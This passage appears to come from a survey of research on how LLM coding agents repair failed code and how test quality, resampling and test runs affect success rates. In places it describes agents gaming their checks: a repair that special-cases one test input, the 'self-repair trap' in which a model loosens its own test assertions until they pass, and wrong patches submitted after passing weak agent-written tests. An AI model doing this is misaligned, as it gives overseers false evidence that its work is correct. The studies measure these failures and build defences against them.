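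The result also varied between models. Fresh programs did clearly better for both Qwen models. For Gemma-4-26B, localized editing was 2.9 points ahead, which could be due to chance. Jha then ran a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, on 62 programs, where 11.9% of fresh attempts and 0.6% of localized ones succeeded.

Anchoring occurred here too. In 48.9% of localized attempts, the model wrote back exactly the lines the scaffold had removed. When Jha widened the typical edit from one line to five, fewer than 5% of attempts reproduced the removed lines, but fresh programs still did better. A localized attempt used about 22 output tokens, against 371 for a fresh program, but 16 localized attempts solved 6.8% of the tasks in total, while the first fresh attempt alone solved 10.1%.

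These tests determined only which lines the model replaced, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where a fault is. A message with the failing input and expected value might have helped more.

### Why sixteen attempts count for about three

Jha's results also provide a check on the formula for k attempts. With q = 0.101 and k = 16,

1 − (1 − 0.101)¹⁶ ≈ 0.82

The formula predicts that 16 fresh attempts would solve 82% of the tasks, or about 144 of 176. They solved 49, or 27.8%.

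The formula fails because 10.1% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. The fresh attempts produced about 285 correct programs, all on the same 49 tasks. Those tasks averaged nearly six successes in 16 attempts, and the other 127 had none. If q were 36% on each of the 49 tasks and zero on the rest, the average would still be 10.1%, but 16 attempts would solve only those 49.

Attempts at the same task are therefore correlated, because a failure suggests that the task is hard for the model, which makes another failure more likely. Three independent attempts with q = 0.101 would solve 27% of the tasks, about as many as Jha's 16 attempts did. This happens whenever q varies between tasks, because extra attempts at an easy task are mostly wasted.

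Researchers therefore have to run the blind attempts, since the single-attempt success rate sets the baseline too high. Information about the failure can help most on tasks like those 127, which repeated attempts did not solve. Localized editing solved at most three of them.

### Where guidance beat another attempt

Other experiments have found large gains over resampling, though under different conditions. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs in which several agents worked together on web tasks such as finding information or changing a page. Their system records every step, and when a judge finds a suspicious one, such as an action repeated without progress, it replays the run up to that point, adds an instruction about the problem and lets the agents continue.

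This targeted intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures in one attempt, while restarting the task repaired 6.90% in up to three. The same kind of replay from a random step, with no information about the problem, repaired 3.73%, so replay alone doesn't explain the gain. The experiment changed the step and the instruction together, so their separate effects are unknown. General criticism did worse than restarting, repairing 4.29% when the agents reflected on their failed answer and 3.73% with a separate critic.

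Some of the successful reruns were luck. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. A rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, but its output included an acknowledgment that the figure was based on general historical patterns, not the required data. Chance also produced failures: when Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

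The rerun baseline may have been weak, though, because Luan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0. Reruns at temperature 0 tend to resemble one another, so a rerun is less likely to succeed where an earlier attempt failed. Verma and Jha used 0.8 for their fresh programs.

Temperature also complicates a result on code that favours repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares up to five rounds of repair at temperature 0 with five independent samples at 0.8 on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat sampling for three of the four models, the exception being the one with 8 billion parameters, and used 11 to 54% fewer tokens. Some of that reduction may come from stopping early, because a repair loop ends when a program passes, while parallel sampling always generates all five programs. Verma's blind condition also stopped at the first success,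 and it used fewer tokens than repair.

In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had models write short programs to control a simulated robot arm. After each failure, the simulator reset. A set of rules assigned the failure one of 14 labels and added that label's fixed instruction to the prompt, such as to lift the object after grasping it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this feedback recovered 85.3% of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for blind resampling.

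But the feedback did not have to match the failure. When Aphale and Singh gave the model instructions for a different kind of failure on the same task, it recovered 86.1%, the same as with one fixed instruction per task. Given the uncertainty in these results, matching could still raise or lower recovery by up to about five points. When the model edited the failed program using the matching feedback, it recovered only 21.4%, although that condition also changed the wording of the request.

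The instructions seem to have worked by supplying general advice about the task that the original prompt lacked. Aphale and Singh tested this by giving the fixed instruction from the start on 700 new scenes. Success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts the model had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% with matched feedback and 73.1% with blind resampling. The new prompt also changed the general instructions, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement.

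This kind of advice can also be wrong. One task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, but the instruction for a failed grasp said to hold the object at its centre. On that task, feedback recovered 82.5% of failures and blind resampling recovered 97.5%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, feedback and resampling solved the same 52 of 55 failures on a stacking task.

### Model size and task length

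Starting again takes little work when a task needs only one short function, but on a repository task the agent may have to find the relevant files a second time. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares retrying with feedback to starting fresh on repository tasks, with two attempts per task. Among tasks that the base model had failed, a second attempt with feedback solved 11.6%, and a fresh attempt solved 13.7%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the figures were 15.7% and 18.6%. Feedback did better only after training on recovery from failed attempts, solving 19.0% compared with 17.0% for a fresh attempt.

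When the specially trained model saw the failed patch without the test evidence, it scored 15.7%, lower than a fresh attempt. İşcan observed the same pattern in models of around a billion parameters, where the old code alone hurt results and evidence about its failure made up the loss. In the trained model, the evidence slightly more than made up the loss. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes a similar result on the benchmark Recovery-Bench, where more context from a failed attempt can hurt a later agent in long terminal tasks.

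| Study | Models | Tasks | Feedback or targeted editing against a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Short functions and contest problems | From slightly worse to modestly better |
| Verma | 1.3B to 7B | Short functions | Worse at 1.3B to 3B, no clear difference at about 7B |
| İşcan | 0.5B to 1.5B | Short functions | Equal |
| *How Many Tries Does It Take?* | 8B and three stronger models | Short functions | Equal or better, except at 8B |
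| Jha | 24B to 32B | Single functions and classes | Worse for three of four models |
| Luan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Web tasks with many steps | Better with targeted help, worse with general criticism |
| Aphale and Singh | 3B to 32B | Short robot programs | Better for small models on most tasks, equal at 32B |
| *FC-SWE* | A base model and two trained versions | Repository tasks | Worse before special training, better after |

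Model size alone does not explain these differences, because Jha's models were larger than Verma's and editing still did worse. Including the failed program in the prompt hurt results in several experiments, and the largest gains in robot control came from prompts without it. The evidence on long coding tasks is thin, consisting of one comparison on repositories with two attempts per task.

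## How the source and quality of tests change the effect

Most of the experiments so far used correct tests, because the tests came with the benchmark. An agent on a real task often has to write its own tests, which can be wrong. Reflexion reported early on that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests were correct. The same feedback loop can raise or lower the number of correct programs, depending on who wrote the tests.

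### Two errors in an agent-written test

An agent-written test can pass wrong code or reject correct code. The test `median([5]) == 5` passes the first median program, which never sorts the list. The test `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` rejects every correct program, because the right answer is 2.5. A revision loop stops when a test passes wrong code, and the agent submits the wrong program. If the test rejects correct code, the scaffold prompts the model to repair it, and the model can pass the test only by making the program wrong.

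*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own tests with the benchmark's. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests per problem, then could revise the program up to twice. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved. "Verdict" means the model learned only whether its program was right, and "full result" adds the input, the expected value and the actual value.

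| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, full result | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, full result | Own tests, recorded trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Every model improved with the benchmark's tests. But when given full results from its own tests, each did worse than if it had submitted its first program, and Claude lost almost ten points.

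The accuracy of the tests explains much of this. GPT-4o predicted the right output for 89.8% of its HumanEval tests, but only 59.2% of its ten-test suites had no wrong outputs. Its first program was correct on 87.8% of the problems, so on at least 28.6% of them (87.8 minus 59.2) a correct program failed because of a wrong test. The program was wrong on only 12.2% of the problems, so a failure on GPT-4o's own tests was more than twice as likely to come from a bad test as from a bad program. The other three models wrote fully correct suites for only 44.5% to 56.7% of the problems.

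When more of the first programs are wrong, a failed test more often points to a real bug. On 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's first programs solved only 46.0%. Pass/fail results from its own tests raised the score to 49.1%, mostly through gains on medium-difficulty problems. The other three models still gained nothing overall.

On both benchmarks, models given full results from their own tests never did better after two rounds than models given only the pass/fail verdict, and they usually did worse. A wrong expected value gives the model a specific wrong output to aim for, while a wrong verdict leaves it free to reread the task.

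Chen and colleagues therefore tried withholding the verdict as well. The columns for verdicts and full results show results with what they call post-execution feedback, which depends on comparing the program's final output with the expected one. The last column shows results with in-execution feedback, which contains only the test input and the values of the variables after each block of code, as in the debugger LDB. The model has to judge whether those values fit the task. No wrong expected output can reach the prompt, and more than 90% of the inputs that the models wrote were valid.

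On HumanEval+, leaving out the unreliable part of the feedback beat giving full results for all four models, but it seldom beat the first program by much. A gain of 0.6 points there equals one problem. On LiveCodeBench, the gains after two rounds ranged from 0.5 to 1.6 points. Leaving out the unreliable feedback removed most of the harm but added little beyond that.

### UTGen and UTDebug

Tests whose answers an agent is sure of find few bugs. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured this trade-off on 170 MBPP+ problems, each with a faulty program that already passed between 50% and 95% of the tests. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests from the task description alone, 26.3% of its inputs exposed the bug and 57.3% of its expected outputs were right. When the researchers showed it the faulty program and asked for a test that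 would break it, 39.8% of the inputs exposed the bug, but only 40.8% of the outputs were right. The share of tests with both a bug-exposing input and a correct output rose only from 13.5% to 14.7%. Even GPT-4o achieved both only a third of the time.

The UTGen training method builds examples from coding problems that have a known solution. A model introduces errors into the solution and proposes inputs, and the method keeps the inputs for which the faulty and correct versions produce different outputs. The correct version supplies the expected output, and a model writes out the reasoning that leads to it. Supervised training on these examples raised the share of tests that both exposed the bug and had the correct expected output to 20.2% for the 7B model, and from 29.4% to 34.7% for Qwen2.5 32B.

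Most of the tests were still wrong or useless, so Prasad and colleagues designed a debugging loop, UTDebug, that tolerates bad tests. For each input, the model predicts the output eight times, and the loop takes the most common answer or discards the test if the predictions are too divided. The loop collects several tests this way, normally three, and debugs the program on one that fails. It keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the whole set rises.

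Suppose the median function has the three tests below. The first program passes two of them, and the model edits it in response to the failure on `[3,1,2]`.

| Program | `[3,1,2]`, expects 2 | `[5]`, expects 5 | `[1,2,9]`, expects 2 | Tests passed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 of 3 | – |
| Returns the last element | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 of 3 | Discard |
| Sorts the list first | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 of 3 | Keep |
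| Special-cases `[3,1,2]` | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 of 3 | Keep |

The rule stops an edit that fixes one test by breaking another. It also limits the damage from a test with a wrong expected value, since an edit that satisfies such a test will often fail the correct ones. But it doesn't prevent special-casing, because an exception for one input doesn't change the results for the others.

On a broader set of 325 faulty MBPP+ programs, Qwen2.5 7B repaired 37.5% in three rounds using UTGen's tests. It repaired 34.4% without the check of each edit against the whole set of tests, and 26.2% without the majority vote on expected outputs. Getting the expected outputs right mattered more than screening the edits.

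The source of the tests mattered even more for Qwen2.5 32B on the 170 harder programs. With no tests, relying on its own criticism of the code, it repaired 32.9%. In the same loop, it repaired 22.9% with tests written from the description alone and 45.3% with UTGen's tests. These experiments understate the danger of tests that reject correct code. Every program was faulty at the start, so such tests could do no harm in the first round, whereas they did harm on many problems in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

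### What a reproduction test has to rule out

When agents work on a bug in a repository, the test they usually write is a bug-reproduction test, which tries to trigger the reported fault. Researchers normally count such a test as valid if it is fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this standard is too weak when the test has to guide a repair.

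One of its examples comes from SymPy, where a printing function left out the brackets around a fraction in a denominator and so changed the meaning of the formula. A correct fix widens the check that decides when brackets are needed. An incorrect fix simplifies the expression before printing, which removes the troublesome pattern. Three generated tests failed on the original code. One compared the printed text of two expressions with the exact correct text, and only the correct fix passed. Another checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string, and both fixes passed. The third checked for the simplified formula, so the incorrect fix passed and the correct one failed.

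Tan and colleagues sorted tests this way at scale by having a model write plausible but wrong variants of the developers' fix. They called a valid test lax if it let through many variants that the official test rejected, and rigorous if it let through few. They called a test misaligned if it rejected the developers' own fix. They then gave each test to a repair agent running GPT-5-mini and compared the agent's resolve rate with its rate on the same issues without the test.

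| Generated test | Number of tests | Resolved without it (%) | Resolved with it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3 | 75.8 | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5 | 40.9 | −3.6 |

All of the benefit came from the rigorous tests, so a test can reproduce a bug faithfully and still not help the agent fix it. The cutoff between lax and rigorous was the median of the valid tests, which makes half of them lax by construction. The result therefore does not mean that half of all valid tests are useless in any absolute sense.

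### One author for the patch and the test

The same oversight can affect both the patch and the test, as in the empty-list example from the first section. Tan and colleagues measured how often a wrong patch and an invalid test occur together when one agent writes both in a single episode. The patch was wrong on 38.3% of the issues, and the test was invalid on 27.7%. If these errors were independent, they would occur together on 10.6% of the issues (0.383 × 0.277). They occurred together on 19.9%, 1.87 times as often.

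Part of that excess would probably remain if two unrelated agents wrote the patch and the test, because some issues are hard or vague for everyone. The figure of 1.87 therefore reflects both shared misreadings and the difficulty of the issues themselves. These differences in difficulty between tasks also made repeated attempts less useful than the formula for k attempts predicts.

In 80 of the 166 issues that this agent failed to fix, its wrong fix passed a valid test. Other agents show a similar gap between their own tests and the official ones. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports that the agent's own tests had passed at least once in 81.2% of a group of failed Claude Code repairs and in all of the corresponding Codex repairs.

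*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests written by agents and people in open-source projects and finds that agents use weak assertions, such as checking only that a value exists, more often than people do, but not by a large margin. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) finds that the test files agents write during repair episodes contain more statements that print values than statements that check them. When a test only prints a value, the model that wrote the patch has to judge whether the value is correct.

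A scaffold can make the test harder to satisfy as the episode goes on. CoHarden, a system by Tan and colleagues, requires the agent to write a test before it edits the source code. Once the agent has a fix, the system creates deliberately wrong variants of it and runs them against the current test and the one from the previous round. If the current test accepts variants that the previous one rejected, the agent has to tighten it. With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden resolved 69.4% of the issues, 8.0 percentage points more than the same agent writing the patch and test together in the usual way.

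But an agent that is allowed to revise its test can also weaken it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a self-repair trap, in which a model that keeps repairing a failing test gradually moves to assertions that are easier to pass. The alternative is to prevent the agent doing the repairs from changing the test.

### ExecCritic's separate agents and frozen test

ExecCritic (Tao et al., September 2026) uses one agent to write the test and another to repair the code. The Test agent sees the issue and the unrepaired repository but no patch. It submits a test, the exact command to run it, and a short statement of the behaviour the test checks, including the evidence for that behaviour and the other interpretations the agent considered.

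The scaffold runs the test on a clean copy of the unrepaired code. If the test passes there, or cannot run properly, the Test agent can try again, up to five submissions in all. The scaffold freezes the first test that runs properly and fails. If none does, the Repair agent's first patch goes to the official tests without revision.

The Repair agent writes its first patch without the test. The scaffold then runs the frozen test on the patch and returns limited output if the patch fails. The agent cannot read the test's code and can edit only source code, so it cannot pass by weakening the test. It may submit a patch that still fails if it concludes that the test is wrong.

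Requiring a failure on the unrepaired code removes tests that the bug does not affect. `median([5]) == 5` would not qualify, because the first median program already passes it. `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2` would qualify, because the program returns 3, even though the test is also wrong (the correct median is 2.5). A failure shows only that the code's behavior does not match the test. The researchers therefore also ran each test on the developers' fix, without showing the result to either agent, and counted the test as valid if it passed.

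The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs. The Repair agent was always Qwen-3.5-35B, and only the tests changed.

| Source of the test | Issues with a valid test (%) | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 22.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B after test training | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| Official fail-to-pass tests (oracle feedback) | – | 69.4 |

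Qwen's own tests lowered the agent's score by 3.9 points, about 20 of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5.6's tests raised it by about the same amount. Every condition with a test used the same loop and limit of five revisions, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the 12-point spread between them. The experiment did not include blind resampling with an equal budget, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain over no test.

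The untrained Qwen model's tests still did harm when a separate agent wrote them in its own conversation. Tao and colleagues point out that this separation keeps the test away from the patch but does not make the two agents' errors statistically independent. Two copies of one model can misread an issue in the same way.

The untrained model's tests still did harm after the researchers had trained the Repair agent to fix code and use feedback. They lowered its resolve rate from 68.3% without a test to 64.6%. With the trained Test agent, the rate was 72.6%.

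A good test can help an agent find the faulty code, as an issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, shows. Sphinx split the parameter type `dict(str, str)` at the comma and printed half of it in the wrong place. The Repair agent first edited an unrelated parser. The output of a generated test showed the expected text beside the garbled text, and over two rounds the agent moved to the file that did the splitting and corrected it. The patch passed the official tests, which used square brackets instead of the generated test's parentheses.

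### GPT-5.6 on Verified and Pro

Tao and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 do both jobs. The table gives its resolve rates.

| Benchmark | No test (%) | GPT-5.6's tests (%) | Oracle feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |

On Verified, the model's own tests delivered about half of the gain from oracle feedback, but on Pro they delivered 0.7 of a possible 11.8 points. The researchers attribute the difference to coverage. The median Verified task has one official fail-to-pass test and the average is 3.03, compared with a median of 3 and an average of 14.43 on Pro. ExecCritic's Test agent writes a test for one coherent behaviour, which may cover all of a Verified task but only a fraction of a Pro task. The researchers note that this comparison does not isolate coverage from the other differences between the benchmarks.

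Pro's faulty tasks may be one such difference, because when a description omits a requirement, oracle feedback can reveal it but a test written from the issue cannot.

### Training a model to write better tests

The trained Test agent started as the same Qwen model whose tests had done harm. Tao and colleagues first trained it to imitate 5,000 episodes in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote tests. That raised the share of issues with a valid test from 22.2% to 39.6%, and using 10,000 episodes gave no further improvement. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 62.2%.

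The reward penalises both errors of a generated test. A test earns nothing unless it fails on the unrepaired code and passes on the developers' fix. If it does both, the training system runs it on up to eight other patches that the official tests have already marked as correct or incorrect, and computes the balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (TPR + TNR)

TPR is the share of correct patches that the test passes, and TNR is the share of incorrect patches that it rejects. Balanced accuracy (BA) is the mean of the two. A BA of 1 earns the full reward of 1.0, a BA of at least 0.8 but below 1 earns 0.5, and a lower BA earns 0.2. For example, a test that passes all four correct patches but rejects only two of four incorrect ones has BA = ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75 and earns 0.2. An agent that submits no usable test gets −0.2, and unnecessarily long episodes can halve a positive reward.

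Imitation had to come before reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped it, the reward stayed low, probably because so many of the untrained model's tests were invalid that attempts at the same issue all got the same score. The choice of teacher also mattered. Imitating GPT-5.6, a better test writer, gave 35.4%, and reinforcement learning then added less than a point. GPT-5.6's examples lacked its written reasoning, while DeepSeek's included it, but the two sets also differed in other ways.

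The agent trained only on Python, and its skill at writing tests carried over unevenly to other languages. It wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust issues, 58.3% of C++ issues, 26.1% of C issues and 2.4% of Java issues, so its tests could well do more harm than good in a Java project.

### Tests that cover part of an issue

The coverage problem also appears when the agent has a test from the start. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that normally writes its own reproduction test before it edits the code. They replaced that step with each of three specialised test generators and ran GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The unmodified agent fixed 74 bugs, and the versions with generators fixed 71, 71 and 73.

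Differences of one to three bugs could be due to chance, but better reproduction brought no large gain. One generator produced valid tests for 70 of the issues, and on those the agent fixed only two more than before. On the issues where the generated tests were invalid, all three versions fixed fewer.

Guo and colleagues read the failures and found that a valid test often covered only one of the behaviours an issue described. In one Django issue, the admin pages displayed Chinese text in JSON fields as escape codes. The fault affected two pieces of code, one for the editable form and one for the read-only page. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the escape codes on the read-only page.

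SWE-Doctor, the agent they built in response, lists the behaviours the issue asks for and writes a test for each. A separate debugging agent runs these tests in a debugger, inspects variable values and records where the fault seems to lie and how it leads to the failure. The repairing agent receives these records and the list of behaviours, but not the tests as targets. It has to check the list before it submits.

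Across five models, SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 75.7% of the bugs from Verified, against 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On 107 Python bugs from Pro, it resolved 59.4%, against 50.5%. The larger gain on Pro fits Tao and colleagues' account, since a method that tests several behaviours should help most on tasks that require several. SWE-Doctor also did more work per issue, costing an average of $0.64 on Pro, against $0.52 for mini-SWE-agent.

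Guo and colleagues removed the debugging step and gave the agent the tests directly on 50 of the Pro bugs, using GPT-5.4-mini. The resolve rate fell from 56% to 48%, a difference of four bugs. The whole loss was on issues with invalid tests, where the rate fell from 53.1% with the debugging records to 40.6% without them. On issues with valid tests it was 60.0% either way. The sample is small, but the pattern agrees with the in-execution results on short functions. Running a wrong test still shows what the program did, even when the expected value is useless.

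## Test runs inside repository agents

Most of the repository experiments so far fixed in advance which test the agent would run and when, but agents in ordinary use decide this themselves. SWE-agent, a research scaffold, and OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, give the model a shell for running commands and tools for finding and editing files. mini-SWE-agent provides only the shell. Claude Code is Anthropic's command-line agent, and Codex is OpenAI's.

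An agent can run a reproduction test before its first edit to see where the program goes wrong, and again afterwards to check the patch. It can also run the project's own tests to look for regressions, meaning behaviour that the edit broke. Each run takes time, and its output fills part of the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

### What agents run, and when

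*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues) found an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public traces, the step-by-step logs behind submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard. The table shows six of the combinations on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Model | Test runs per task | Runs in the last third of the episode (%) | Runs in which all tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 3.3 | 29.4 | 45.8 |
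| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 7.5 | 35.6 | 30.4 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 4.1 | 49.9 | 68.1 |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.7 | 53.7 | 70.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5 | 49.1 | 78.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 76.3 | 58.0 |

Two models in the same scaffold can differ by a factor of four or five. Late runs also passed more often than early ones. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% of the runs in the first third of the episode passed, compared with 72% in the last third. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that agents come to understand the task better. But a run meant to reproduce a bug should fail, and early runs mostly come before there is a fix, so the pass rate would rise even if the agent learned nothing from the runs.

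Reproducing a bug can be difficult. In *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to demonstrate a bug by running code, Codex succeeded in 68.9% of cases and Claude Code in 59.4%. Supplying information about the program's execution raised the success rates of the six agents tested by only 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

### Repairs with and without test runs

The traces cannot show whether the runs helped, so Lin and colleagues varied the agents' access to execution. They used the first 100 tasks each from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each task under five settings, making 3,000 attempts in total.

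In the most restrictive setting, the researchers told the agent not to run tests or project scripts and left the project's dependencies uninstalled. The agent could still read every file, including the existing tests, and run small Python commands unrelated to the project. In two other settings, they gave it a budget of one or three test runs. In the fourth, they only reminded it that runs use resources, and in the fifth, they set no limits. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

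| Agent and benchmark | Forbidden | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Averaged over the four rows, the two commercial agents resolved 1.25 percentage points more tasks with free execution than with execution forbidden, a net gain of five tasks in 400. With free execution, they solved 21 tasks that the same agent failed without it, and failed 16 that the same agent solved without it. The difference was not statistically significant in any row.

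The savings depended on the agent. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and 0.9% fewer on Verified, where it took as long as it did with test runs. Codex ran only about three tests per task when unrestricted, so the ban removed less work.

Claude Code still launched about 0.8 test runs per task despite the ban. Missing dependencies blocked some of them, and fewer than 0.4 per task produced a clear pass or fail, compared with about five under free execution. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified condition with the test commands blocked in the tool itself. Claude Code then resolved 63%, against 67% with free execution. The gap was a little larger but still within the range of chance.

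The budgets were guidelines that the scaffold did not enforce. Claude Code launched more than six test runs per task on a budget of one, so the middle columns of the table are weak evidence about the effect of limiting test runs. OpenCode's best results, on a budget of one, are especially hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues suggest that the cap kept test output from crowding the model's context, but on Lite, OpenCode launched more runs per task under that budget (12.9) than with no limit (10.7), and it also used more input tokens.

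### Why the runs changed so few outcomes

On the tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited a correct file in 97.4% of cases with execution and 98.3% without, so running code before an edit did not appear to help it find the faulty file. It had run a reproduction in 55% of these tasks, and about half of those runs returned something that pointed to the faulty code, such as a stack trace or a line number. The others failed because of a broken environment or returned nothing informative. Codex reproduced the bug in only 6% of the tasks it solved both ways.

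A test run after an edit can help only if it reveals a mistake the agent can then correct. When allowed to run code freely, Claude Code made one edit and never revised it on 54% of the tasks, and Codex did so on 60.5%. Many of the runs after an edit therefore confirmed a patch that the agent then submitted unchanged.

Most failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks. Among failed tasks on which the agent ran a test after its first edit, this happened in 65 of 80 for Claude Code and 52 of 52 for Codex. The Claude Code figure may be a little too high because the group may include some successful repairs. Lin and colleagues describe the group as tasks that failed both with and without execution, but their table of outcomes lists only 58 such tasks. The group contains 84 before the restriction to tasks with a later test run, which is exactly the number that Claude Code failed in at least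 one of the two settings.

OpenCode failed earlier in the process. It ran a test after editing on only 90 of its 172 failed tasks, and it got a passing run on 10 of those 90. Better tests would have helped this model less, because its patches seldom passed even its own tests.

### Asking agents to write more or fewer tests

Lin and colleagues controlled whether an agent could run tests, while Zhi Chen and colleagues studied whether it wrote new ones in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They collected 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of Verified. The agent's default prompt only advises the model to "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust" and leaves other testing decisions to it.

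The first 3,000 runs came from six models with this default prompt. The table lists each model's resolve rate, the share of tasks on which it wrote at least one test file, and the total numbers of assertions and value-printing statements in those files.

| Model | Resolved (%) | Tasks with a new test file (%) | Assertions | Statements that print a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 2,159 | 8,462 |
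| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 62.0 | 466 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.6 | 1,527 | 9,758 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 98.6 | 3,115 | 16,885 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 88.4 | 1,529 | 7,709 |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file on 12 of 500 tasks and still finished within three points of the best model. It could also run the project's existing tests or try out code in the shell, which this count excludes.

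The files contain about five print statements for every assertion, which suggests that agents use them largely to see what the program does. More than half of the assertions in each model's files check for an exact value, so the model has to work out the right answer in advance. The wrong expected values that misled models on short functions came from this kind of prediction.

Models also ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed, 6.45 times on average against 4.82 on tasks they solved. This difference probably reflects the tasks more than the effect of testing, because an agent that is stuck keeps trying. Zhi Chen and colleagues used the remaining 2,000 runs for a more informative comparison, between different prompts on the same tasks. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write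 any.

| Model and new instruction | Tasks on which the model changed its behaviour as asked (%) | Tasks solved, old prompt | Tasks solved, new prompt | 95% interval for the change (points) | Input tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2 | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8 | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 68.0 | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0 |
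| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 74.6 | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9 |

The totals changed by 0 to 13 tasks out of 500. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed under the old prompt and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these changes would probably appear if the same prompt were run twice, but each condition ran only once per task, so there is no way to tell how many.

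Extra test files did not help GPT-5.2 or Gemini. The case for banning them is weaker, since both models solved slightly fewer tasks when told to stop writing them, and the intervals include a loss of about six points. Zhi Chen and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the two prompts are equally effective. Some of the old and new runs also used different scaffold versions or accessed the model through different providers.

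Neither study removed all feedback. The models that Zhi Chen and colleagues told to write no tests could still run the repository's tests, and the agents that Lin and colleagues kept from running tests could still read them.

### Test-first instructions and regressions

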